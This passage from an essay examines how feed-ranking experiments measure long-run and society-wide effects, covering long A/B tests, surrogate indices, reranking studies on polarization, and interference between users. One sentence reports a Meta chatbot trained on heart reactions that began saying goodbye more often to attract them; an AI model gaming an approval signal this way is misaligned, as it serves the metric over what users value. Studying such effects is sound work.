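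If the company stopped the extra notifications after week 4, the immediate gain would disappear at once, but most of the learned loss would remain the following week. Researchers can therefore measure what users have learned by giving both groups the same version again and looking for a remaining difference.

### Long experiments at technology companies

Google used this method to study ads on its search pages, as described in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). The researchers tested whether people who see many poor ads become less inclined to click on any ads, which they call ads blindness. They showed two groups different selections of ads, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any difference in clicking then had to come from the earlier exposure.

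This method gives no answer until the treatment has ended, so the researchers added a second comparison. Each day they showed the new version, for that day only, to a fresh random set of users who normally saw the standard ads. These users saw the same ads as the long-exposed group but had no history with them, so a difference in clicking reflected what the long-exposed group had learned. Across ten changes to the ads, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

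Short tests might have suggested that showing more ads brings in more money. The long studies found strong learned effects on smartphones, and Google cut the ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues identified users by browser cookies, and people who keep a cookie for months may be unusual. They doubt that this difference explains their results, because ad quality reliably predicted how users' clicking would change.

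Facebook had a similar experience with notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, describes a test in which some users received only a few, highly relevant notifications. Visits fell at first, but the team kept the test running because it suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the product more. Visits slowly recovered, and after a year these users were visiting Facebook more often than the control group.

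Short-term and long-term results have also differed when platforms changed how they rank low-quality content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from companies. Facebook removed some quality terms, including penalties for clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a holdout group that stayed on the old ranking.

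In these cases, the content that drew the strongest immediate reaction made the product less attractive over time. A company that trained its ranking on early reactions alone would have chosen the version that was worse even for its own business.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon, however. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and that the literature exaggerates reversals because they make better stories. Microsoft's researchers could find no experiment in which a significant effect in one direction had become significant in the other. The exceptions participants knew of came mainly from changes to content quality, from games that pressed players too hard for money, and from pricing.

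This reassurance is limited because companies run few long experiments and stop most ordinary tests that produce very large effects, so the surviving long tests are not a random sample. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce. The concern about content quality is also the one closest to the worry about approval signals, since it arises where people's immediate reactions poorly predict what they value later.

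The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. Pinterest found that adding notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Other effects grow. Participants in the workshop said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it follows an exponential curve, a one-week test would capture only about 15% of the final effect and a two-week test about 28%:

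1 − 2^(−7/30) ≈ 0.15 and 1 − 2^(−14/30) ≈ 0.28

Different outcomes in the same experiment can also develop at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes an 18-month experiment in which the music service Pandora changed the number of ads per hour for more than seven million users. The effect on paid subscriptions settled in under six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year. A test that ended once subscriptions had stabilized would have been too short to measure the full effect on listening.

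### Predicting the long run from the first weeks

Most companies cannot wait a year before every decision, so they use a surrogate outcome, a short-term measure that stands in for a later result. Doctors do the same when they judge a cancer drug by tumor size before they know how long patients will live.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several short-term measures into one prediction. The method needs two sets of data. The experiment records who received the new version and their short-term outcomes S, but not the long-term outcome Y. A second dataset, usually from ordinary users in the past, records both S and Y but not the treatment. Researchers use the second dataset to work out what value of Y to expect from people with given short-term outcomes s and background characteristics x:

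surrogate index = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the two groups. Suppose past data suggest that each extra day of use in the first week goes with 1.5 more days of use in the twelfth month, and each saved post with 0.5 more. If a new feed raises first-week use by 0.10 days but lowers the number of saved posts by 0.04, the predicted effect on the twelfth month is

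1.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.04) = 0.13 days.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California that had run as an experiment at four sites. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from the other three. Predictions based on employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters came close to the program's actual effects over nine years. For average employment, the standard error was also 35% smaller than with the long-term data, because the method leaves out much of the random variation in people's later outcomes.

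The prediction is valid only if the experiment compares its groups fairly, the short-term outcomes relate to the long-term outcome in the same way in both datasets, and a condition called surrogacy holds. Surrogacy means that once we know a person's short-term outcomes and background, knowing which version they received doesn't help predict the long-term outcome. This requires the version to affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes.

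This condition fails when a treatment affects the long-term outcome in ways the surrogates do not capture. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise later earnings by improving social skills that test scores do not measure. The X experiment suggests that something similar could happen with feeds. If the algorithm changes opinions through the accounts people start following, an index built from first-week likes and viewing time would miss part of the effect. A permanent change to a product poses a more general problem, because it keeps affecting users after the company has measured the surrogates.

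Even when a change affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates, they can mislead if something else influences both them and that outcome. People with plenty of free time use an app more this week and will probably use it more next year, so past data will exaggerate how much an extra visit this week increases next year's use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this bias can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

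Researchers cannot test surrogacy with the two datasets that the method normally uses, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. They need some experiments that ran long enough to measure that outcome. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) uses 200 such tests from Netflix to compare early predictions with results after two months. The predictions and results agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time.

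That figure is less impressive than it looks, because nearly four-fifths of the tests had no significant effect at two months, and always predicting "no effect" would have been right for all of those. The index did less well at identifying changes to launch. The two-month results supported launching 79% of the changes that the index favored, and the index identified 65% of the changes that those results favored. That may be good enough for a company choosing among many small improvements, but two months is short compared with the years over which critics expect social harms to develop.

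### When the surrogate becomes the target

A surrogate that predicts well can stop doing so once someone optimizes it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a company whose past experiments show that people who return within seven days are more likely to be active after 60 days. A team might then raise seven-day returns by sending everyone a weekly notification. The surrogate improves, but the past relationship came from changes that gave people a better reason to return, so it is weak evidence of what a weekly reminder will do.

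Choosing among many candidates makes this more likely. Suppose that, of 100 possible changes, 95 improve the product slightly and raise seven-day returns by 1%, while five are tricks that raise returns by 3% but annoy users in the long run. The surrogate correctly predicts the direction of the long-run effect for 95 of the changes, but a team that launches the five with the highest scores will launch only the tricks. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, which gives them many chances to make this mistake.

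Training an AI model on an approval signal is a far wider search, because each update favors whatever behavior raises the predicted signal. In one small example, Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions, and it began saying goodbye more often. A heart on a goodbye may once have been a reasonable sign that the conversation had gone well, but the more frequent goodbyes made it a weaker one.

Companies can limit the problem by checking their surrogates against new long-run experiments of the same type. Participants in the workshop warned that an index learned from notification tests may be badly wrong for ranking tests, and that it can go out of date even for notifications as teams invent new kinds of notifications. They also preferred simple surrogates to complex ones, partly because staff must understand why a prediction changed to judge whether to trust it.

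Checking a surrogate for political attitudes or dependence would be harder. A company can check its logs to see whether a user is still active after a year, but it would have to survey the same people repeatedly to learn how their attitudes or relationships had changed. The long product experiments described above tracked visits, viewing time, listening, subscriptions and ad clicks. They help show how slowly behavior can respond to a change, but they provide no tested formula for predicting changes in attitudes, dependence or relationships from a week of likes or thumbs-up ratings.

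## Experiments that reranked divisive and bridging posts

Replacing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, and their effects on polarization may cancel out. A reranking experiment moves one kind of post up or down and leaves most of the feed unchanged, so researchers can more easily tell what caused any change in attitudes. Around the 2024 US election, two teams ran such experiments without the platforms' help, and both reported small reductions in hostility between the parties.

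### How a browser extension changes a feed

Experiments on a platform's features generally need the company's cooperation, which companies rarely give, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). A browser extension lets researchers run experiments without that cooperation. When someone opens X on a computer, the platform sends the browser a batch of posts. The extension intercepts the batch and forwards it to the researchers' server, where a language model or a smaller classifier scores the text of each post. The server sends the posts back in a new order, and the user sees what looks like an ordinary feed.

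The control group installs the extension too, and its posts go through the same process but come back in their original order. The process can add a few seconds, and a slower feed might put people off regardless of how the posts are ordered. The extension also records what both groups saw, so researchers don't have to rely on the company's data.

The method works in desktop browsers but not in phone apps. It can reorder only posts the platform has already selected, unless the researchers add posts from elsewhere.

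### Hostile political posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used such an extension with 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the design. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about one in ten posts in participants' feeds.

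The team ran two trials side by side, each with its own control group. The extension left every feed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds in one trial, which cut that group's exposure by 91%. In the other trial, it inserted hostile posts that fit the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds, and exposure rose by 23%.

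A day after the trials ended, participants rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more hostile posts were 2.5 points colder than theirs (95% interval −4.79 to −0.17). The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Both intervals only just exclude zero. Their widths imply minimum detectable effects of about 2.8 and 3.3 degrees, larger than the effects the researchers found, so the estimates may well be too high. But two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. If the two effects are the same size, combining them gives about 2.3 degrees, three standard errors from zero.

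When asked short questions inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported feeling 5 points less angry and almost 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted longer than a day.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. They expect any effect on engagement to be small, but their data support this only weakly. In the trial that added hostile posts, the treatment group reposted 1.07% of posts, about double the control group's 0.52%, yet the difference was not significant. A company would want a far larger test before concluding that reranking does not reduce engagement.

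The participants also saw an unusual amount of political content. The researchers admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and on average 32% of the posts participants viewed were political, compared with about 7% for the median Facebook user in 2020. That difference alone might explain why reranking had an effect here when changes to Facebook's feed did not.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

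*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer experiment, which randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five ranking algorithms, each applied to their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds together. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The organizers chose two of the algorithms, and a panel of academics picked the other three from a competition.

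Four of the five were meant to reduce polarization, partly by promoting "bridging" posts, which are posts likely to improve understanding between opposing groups. The organizers' own two algorithms used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that helped fund the study. One of them, called Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, scored each post as follows:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

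The bridging term averages six qualities, such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning. Divisive rhetoric covers fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, while toxicity covers insults and threats. If two posts about a school budget both score 0.5 for bridging, a civil one that scores 0.1 for divisive rhetoric and 0 for toxicity gets a final score of 0.45. One that attacks the other party and scores 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity gets 0. The simpler Uprank Bridging algorithm would rank the two posts equally. Neither formula includes likes, replies or any other approval signal, although the platform had already used such signals to choose the batch.

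The table shows each algorithm's effects compared with the control group, with an asterisk marking p < 0.05. The experience index combines questions about good and bad experiences on the platforms.

| Algorithm | People | Affective polarization (SD) | Experience index (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging: moves bridging posts up | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
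| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic: also moves toxic posts down | 1,400 | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes: swaps political posts for ones that defy party stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval: swaps political posts for ones a language model expects both parties to value | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
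| Add News: inserts posts from reliable news outlets | 1,444 | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD (95% interval about −0.051 to −0.003). Participants felt slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, though neither change was significant by itself. The gap between the two ratings shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100 (interval about −3.0 to 0.1), a widely quoted figure that is significant only at the 10% level.

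The 1.5 degrees includes both warming toward the other party and cooling toward one's own, while the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi's team found in the X experiment includes only warming toward the other party. Stray and colleagues call the two results similar, but if the 1.5-degree change was split about evenly, warmth toward the other party rose by less than one degree.

All five estimates have the same direction. Tom Stafford, a commentator who sees "modest but real benefits" in the results, concludes in *Another algorithm is possible* that the platforms' default algorithms tend to polarize. But the five estimates share one control group. If that group became more polarized by chance, all five algorithms would appear to reduce polarization, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experiments would be. The data also cannot show which algorithm worked best.

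### Who stayed, and how much of their feeds changed

With the 2,729 people in the control group, the six groups add up to 9,709, which is everyone who kept the extension for a week. The total of 9,386 leaves out those who had not completed the first survey. The difference is about 3% and is unlikely to matter.

Attrition is a bigger concern. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, and over 40% removed it within a week. The extension left every feed unchanged for at least the first two weeks, so the algorithms could not have caused these early losses, and the randomization remained intact.

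Later losses could have biased the results. Only 53% of the sample answered either of the two later surveys, though the rate was almost the same in the treatment and control groups. The researchers estimated the effect on attitudes by comparing changes over time:

effect = (later answers − first answers, treated) − (later answers − first answers, control)

Change can't be measured for people who answered only the first survey, so the polarization estimate is based on about 5,000 people. It applies to the kind of people who keep an extension installed and fill in surveys.

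The treatment was small. Participants spent an average of about nine minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser where the extension ran, though half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. Much of their other use was presumably on phones, where the extension did not change their feeds. The attitude results also reflect at most about four months of altered feeds, not six, because two algorithms started in early September, the other three started in October, and the final survey took place in January.

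### Three significant results among ten outcomes

The researchers registered ten primary outcomes in advance and report significant effects on three: polarization, user experience and time on the platforms. If the algorithms had no effect and the outcomes were independent, three or more of the ten would pass the 5% threshold in about 1% of such experiments.

The result for time should probably not count, however. The trial's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), defined that outcome as time summed over all three platforms. The sum fell by 0.19 minutes a day (−0.40 to 0.03), which is not significant at the 5% level. The significant results for time come from a planned breakdown by platform. Excluding time leaves two successes out of ten, and two or more would occur by chance about 9% of the time, which is much less impressive.

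A strict correction for ten outcomes lowers the significance threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.005. The published standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.002 for the worse user experience and 0.024 for the fall in polarization, so only the worse user experience passes. This correction is arguably too strict for polarization, because it was the project's main target and the X experiment had already given reason to expect a fall. Still, anyone who accepts the fall in polarization on this evidence should also accept the worse user experience.

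The experience index was based on whether people reported making meaningful connections, learning something useful, having a negative experience or seeing content they considered bad for the world. It fell by 0.038 SD overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers suggest that news can be depressing and that the posts they inserted may have displaced ones people valued. Add News had the largest estimated effects on both polarization and experience, so a company that chose algorithms by users' reported experience would probably drop it. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic algorithm also reduced polarization, with no significant drop in the experience index.

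Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 partisans on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build entire feeds. The researchers compared an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one and one redesigned to reduce the influence of extreme users. Both alternatives showed people less contentious content while keeping the experience positive. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that the redesigned feed contained fewer toxic and political posts than the engagement-ranked feed, even though nobody had told the algorithm to remove them.

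In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues report that daily time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7% of average use) and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes (about 11%), but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11%). They do not know why X differed. Stafford speculates that X's feed had become so infuriating that users found the alternatives a relief.

The researchers present these averages as covering all five algorithms, but the averages may cover only the two bridging algorithms, whose results they match to within 0.001 minutes on every platform. A simple average of the five separate estimates is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The pattern is the same, but the increase on X is less than half the reported one, and Diverse Approval clearly reduced time there.

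The null result for well-being is more precise than the one for news knowledge. The interval for well-being runs from about −0.04 to 0.03 SD, so any average effect was small. The interval for news knowledge runs from −0.11 to 0.07 SD, which is too wide to rule out a loss as large as the drop in recent-news knowledge among people who left Facebook in 2020. Even Add News, which was designed to inform people, did not detectably raise their knowledge.

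### Likes, replies and users' own judgment

Both extension experiments selected posts by content, but a platform could instead ask people what they want to see. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, engagement matched people's stated wishes fairly well overall but poorly for political tweets. The political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed.

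Some forms of engagement are better guides to users' values than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but slightly negatively with those that X's algorithm promoted (−0.15). A correlation of 1 means that two rankings of values agree perfectly, and −1 means that they are exactly reversed.

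Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had almost no correlation with values (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to argue. X gives replies much more weight than likes, so it may be learning most from the reaction that least reflects what users value. These figures come from only 961 reactions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

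When Milli's team simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted, it was about as hostile toward the other party as the engagement ranking. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied, and the researchers broke the ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. This variant gave users just as much of what they said they wanted, because it only reordered tweets they had rated equally. No one has tried it on a live feed.

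These studies suggest that training on approval signals could polarize people, because engagement ranking promotes hostile posts and hostile posts cool people's feelings toward the other party. The total effect may still be very small. When Piccardi's team removed nearly all hostile posts, those feelings warmed by about two degrees, and switching to a chronological feed removes only the extra hostile posts that the ranking adds. A very small effect would fit the 2023 experiment on X, in which turning the algorithm on had no detectable effect on feelings about the parties.

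### Whether 0.03 SD matters

A fall of 0.027 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile of polarization to the 49th. Participants rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other party, and the new algorithms narrowed that gap by less than 4%.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the researchers agree that this is small but argue that it matters. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of growth. This figure depends on the scale used. On the scale that Allcott and colleagues used for the 2020 experiments, where polarization grows by 0.021 SD a year, the fall equals 1.3 years of growth, with an interval from about 0.2 to 2.4.

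The researchers' stronger argument is that a platform can change its ranking for everyone at once and leave it that way. Conversations, quizzes and other one-time efforts reduce polarization by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect wears off, and someone has to reach each person individually. The researchers also expect their algorithms to have a larger effect if a whole platform adopted them.

A small shift in an average can also move many people into or out of the extremes. Suppose polarization in a population of 100 million follows a bell curve and everyone's level falls by 0.027 SD. The number of people more than 2 SD above the original average would drop by roughly 140,000, from about 2.28 million to 2.13 million. This assumes the most hostile people respond as much as everyone else. The study reports effects by party, race and gender, but not by how hostile people were at the start.

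One reason to call the effect negligible is that it may have no important consequences. People worry about affective polarization mainly because it might lead to violence or weaken democracy, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Support for partisan violence did not fall in this experiment. The estimate was an increase of 0.020 SD, and its interval rules out a reduction of more than about 0.015 SD. Empathy for the other side did not detectably change either.

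*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) calls it a misperception that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization. An effect of 0.027 SD is compatible with that view. Ceren Budak is an author of both that paper and the one reporting this effect. The effect is also compatible with the 2020 null results, whose intervals for removing political ads or reducing like-minded content include reductions of this size. The newer experiment may have detected an effect that the earlier ones were not precise enough to confirm.

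If 0.027 SD less polarization matters because millions of people use these platforms, then a 0.038 SD worse experience matters for the same reason. The two scales measure different things, so we can't use statistics to decide which effect matters more.

A larger and longer experiment could narrow the disagreement. If the true effect is 0.027 SD, an experiment as precise as this one would produce a statistically significant result only about 60% of the time. Raising that to the usual 80% would take about 7,700 people who answer later surveys, instead of 5,000. Repeated surveys over a year or more, continuing after the algorithms are switched off, would show whether the effect grows, levels off or fades. An effect that added 0.027 SD every year would outpace the national trend, but a one-time shift of that size would offset little more than one year of the trend.

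Data on behavior would be more informative than another attitude scale. The extension recorded 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team had not analyzed their text when it announced the results. If participants with the new algorithms wrote fewer hostile posts, the change would also have reached people who never installed the extension, even if it was too small to notice in any one participant. A shift of one or two degrees on a survey scale would be hard to call a social benefit if participants wrote and acted just as before.

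## Why comparing users can miss effects on a society

A new ranking algorithm that changes what some people post also affects their friends, whichever algorithm the friends have. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. Because this effect reaches the control group as well as the treatment group, subtracting one group's average from the other's can remove much of what researchers want to measure.

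### A model with one extra term

Suppose a person's outcome depends both on their own version of a feed and on how many other people have the new version:

outcome = a + b × (own treatment) + c × (share of people treated)

Own treatment is 1 for people with the new version and 0 for everyone else. The constant a is the average outcome if nobody has the new version, b is the direct effect, and c is the spillover when everybody has it. If a test gives the new version to half the population, the averages are

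treatment group: a + b + 0.5c

control group: a + 0.5c

and the difference is b. The spillover changes both averages equally and drops out. A launch to everyone would move the average from a to a + b + c, so the society-wide effect is b + c. With b = 0.02 SD and c = 0.10 SD, the experiment reports 0.02 SD and the true change is 0.12 SD, six times as large. The error is the same whether the test treats 1% of people or 90%, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around 0.02.

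| Direct effect (b) | Spillover (c) | Result of comparing users | Effect of a launch to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

In the third row, a negative spillover cancels the direct effect, so the test detects a change that would vanish after launch. In the last row, the test detects no effect, even though launch would have a sizable one. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram changed the feeds of a tiny fraction of users, so their results are evidence only about b.

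In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) makes the same distinction between local and global interventions. He compares quitting social media to quitting smoking in a crowded, poorly ventilated building. One person who quits still breathes the neighbors' smoke, so a trial of scattered quitters would understate the benefit of everyone quitting. The trial would still help someone decide whether to quit alone, because that decision depends on b.

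The model assumes that spillovers grow in proportion to the share of people treated. But some spillovers may appear only once most of a group has changed, in which case even a large test would miss them.

### Talk between users

Some of the clearest evidence that behavior spreads between users comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two simultaneous tests of the same changes, which reordered videos and the icons in the sharing menu to encourage sharing. Sharing rose by 7.8% in the test that randomized individual users, and by 26.6% in the test that randomized clusters of users who often interacted with one another.

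People who receive a shared video often share something in return. In the individual test, about half of the videos that treated users sent to other participants went to the control group. This presumably increased the control group's sharing too. In the cluster test, only about a tenth of such videos went to the control group.

Even the cluster test probably missed part of the effect. Only 44.7% of shares stayed within a cluster, and most of the rest went to people outside the experiment because the tests covered just 2% of users. If spillovers are proportional to the fraction of a person's contacts who are treated, the individual test measured only the direct effect, b, and the cluster test measured roughly b + 0.45c, where c is the spillover when everyone is treated. That puts c at about 42% and the effect of a full launch, b + c, at about 50%. This is a rough extrapolation from two estimates,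 but it shows how much an individual test could underestimate the effect of a full launch.

Interference caused an underestimate here because sharing prompts more sharing. Political hostility might spread the same way, but people can also react against what their friends post, which would make c negative. Kuaishou measured activity, not attitudes, so its results don't show which happens.

### Creators and news outlets

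When an experiment gives some users a new ranking and leaves others with the old one, creators still write for both groups. If the new ranking rewards angry posts, creators may produce more of them, and people with the old ranking will see those posts too. Comparing the two groups misses this change, so it understates the harm of a ranking that rewards bad content and the benefit of one that rewards good content.

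*Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes a 14-day LinkedIn experiment that grouped creators with the viewers around them and used a ranking designed to get creators more feedback. Creators became more active and more likely to keep using the site. This shows that creators can respond to a change in ranking within two weeks, but it doesn't show that they changed the tone or subject of their posts.

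News outlets may adapt as well. Felton suggests that they could publish more negative stories if people share those more often, which would affect readers who have never used social media. To measure this response, researchers would have to change the feeds of a large part of a country.

Randomizing creators instead of viewers introduces a different error, because creators compete for attention. Suppose two equal groups of creators normally get 100 views each, and giving one group a new algorithm changes the totals to 112 and 88. The creators with the new algorithm appear to be 27% ahead. If every creator had it, each group would get 100 views again.

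In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) found this problem in a test of paid promotion on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video service. Treated videos received 56% of the views, although they made up half of the videos. To check the result, the researchers divided viewers and creators into three separate markets. One ran the ordinary test, one used only the new algorithm, and one used only the old algorithm. On one outcome, the ordinary test showed a significant improvement, but comparing the other two markets showed a significant decline.

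### Norms and the cost of leaving alone

Widespread use of a platform can also change how much a person loses by staying off it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks, and made some of the offers real so that students had a reason to answer truthfully.

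TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave while their classmates stayed. They wanted $39 if the researchers also asked the other participants at their university to leave. But they would have paid $24 for all participants there, including themselves, to leave together. If the treatment in the model is leaving TikTok, b is −$55 and b + c is +$24, so c is +$79. A study of people leaving one at a time would get the sign of the collective effect wrong. The pattern was weaker for Instagram, where users wanted $47 to leave alone and would have paid $6 for everyone to leave.

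The published version, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), likewise concludes that the apps benefit students by the usual measure but make them worse off once costs to nonusers are included. But when asked a simpler question, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, although 60% put a negative value on having it on campus. The experiment also covered only whole platforms, college students and four-week periods. Its results may not apply to a switch from one ranking algorithm to another, which might hardly affect anyone's fear of missing out.

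### Algorithms that learn from both groups

Interference can occur even if users never meet. In many A/B tests, the old and new algorithms both keep learning from a common pool of data. If the new algorithm recommends recent videos more often, users' reactions help the old algorithm learn which of those videos are popular, and it may start recommending them to the control group.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They studied a large recommender system that gave some countries an algorithm favoring recent content. In the other countries, viewing of recent content rose most where people's tastes overlapped most with those in the treated countries. This is what one would expect if data from the treated countries had changed recommendations elsewhere. However, this is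 a correlation across countries, and viewing could have changed for other reasons at the same time.

This kind of sharing often makes two algorithms look more alike than they are, because the control group receives part of the treatment. It can also make the worse algorithm look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) works out when that happens. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. It has to balance exploring uncertain options with exploiting the one that has done best so far.

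Suppose a "greedy" algorithm chooses between two videos, one that 80% of viewers like and one that 20% like. It shows each video once and from then on shows whichever has the higher share of likes. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the first viewer of the good video dislikes it and the first viewer of the poor one likes it. The good video's share is then zero and the poor one's stays above zero, so the algorithm never shows the good video again. From then on, it gets an average of 0.6 fewer likes per viewer than it would by showing the good video.

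Now suppose the other half of the users are served by a second algorithm that keeps testing both videos, and the two algorithms pool their data. The tests soon show which video is better, and the greedy algorithm switches to it. The exploring algorithm still loses some likes whenever it shows the poor video, while the greedy one benefits from the tests without running any. The greedy algorithm therefore wins the A/B test. If the company then launches it to everyone, it no longer has the exploring algorithm's tests to learn from.

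Li and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs when the greedy algorithm runs alongside either of two standard exploring algorithms. They also show that an A/B test with shared data picks the right winner if the worse algorithm does badly because it explores too much. That algorithm keeps showing poor options too often even with access to the other's data, so it still loses. The proofs cover simple algorithms and options whose quality never changes, so they suggest how real recommenders might behave but don't guarantee it.

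Companies may not know in advance whether an algorithm explores too much or too little, but they often launch a new one in stages. Li and colleagues propose tracking the average outcome across all users as more of them are moved to the algorithm that appeared to win the test. If the average falls, the test may have picked the wrong algorithm.

The correct winner in this sense is only the algorithm that collects more of the chosen reward. If the reward is likes, even a test without symbiosis bias would not measure hostility or dependence.

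### A bedtime campaign that increased late-night use

Recommenders also learn from temporary campaigns. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. It randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos higher in those users' feeds until each user had received one. The researchers followed 200,000 users, half of them assigned to the campaign, for eight weeks after it ended.

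About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group's use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. The difference in total use lasted about six weeks, but night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. The reminders prompted reactions that corrected the estimate, and the recommender kept showing these users more entertainment after the campaign ended. Over the next eight weeks, the treatment group's feeds had a larger share of videos about games, anime and sports than the control group's, and a smaller share about cars, books and current affairs.

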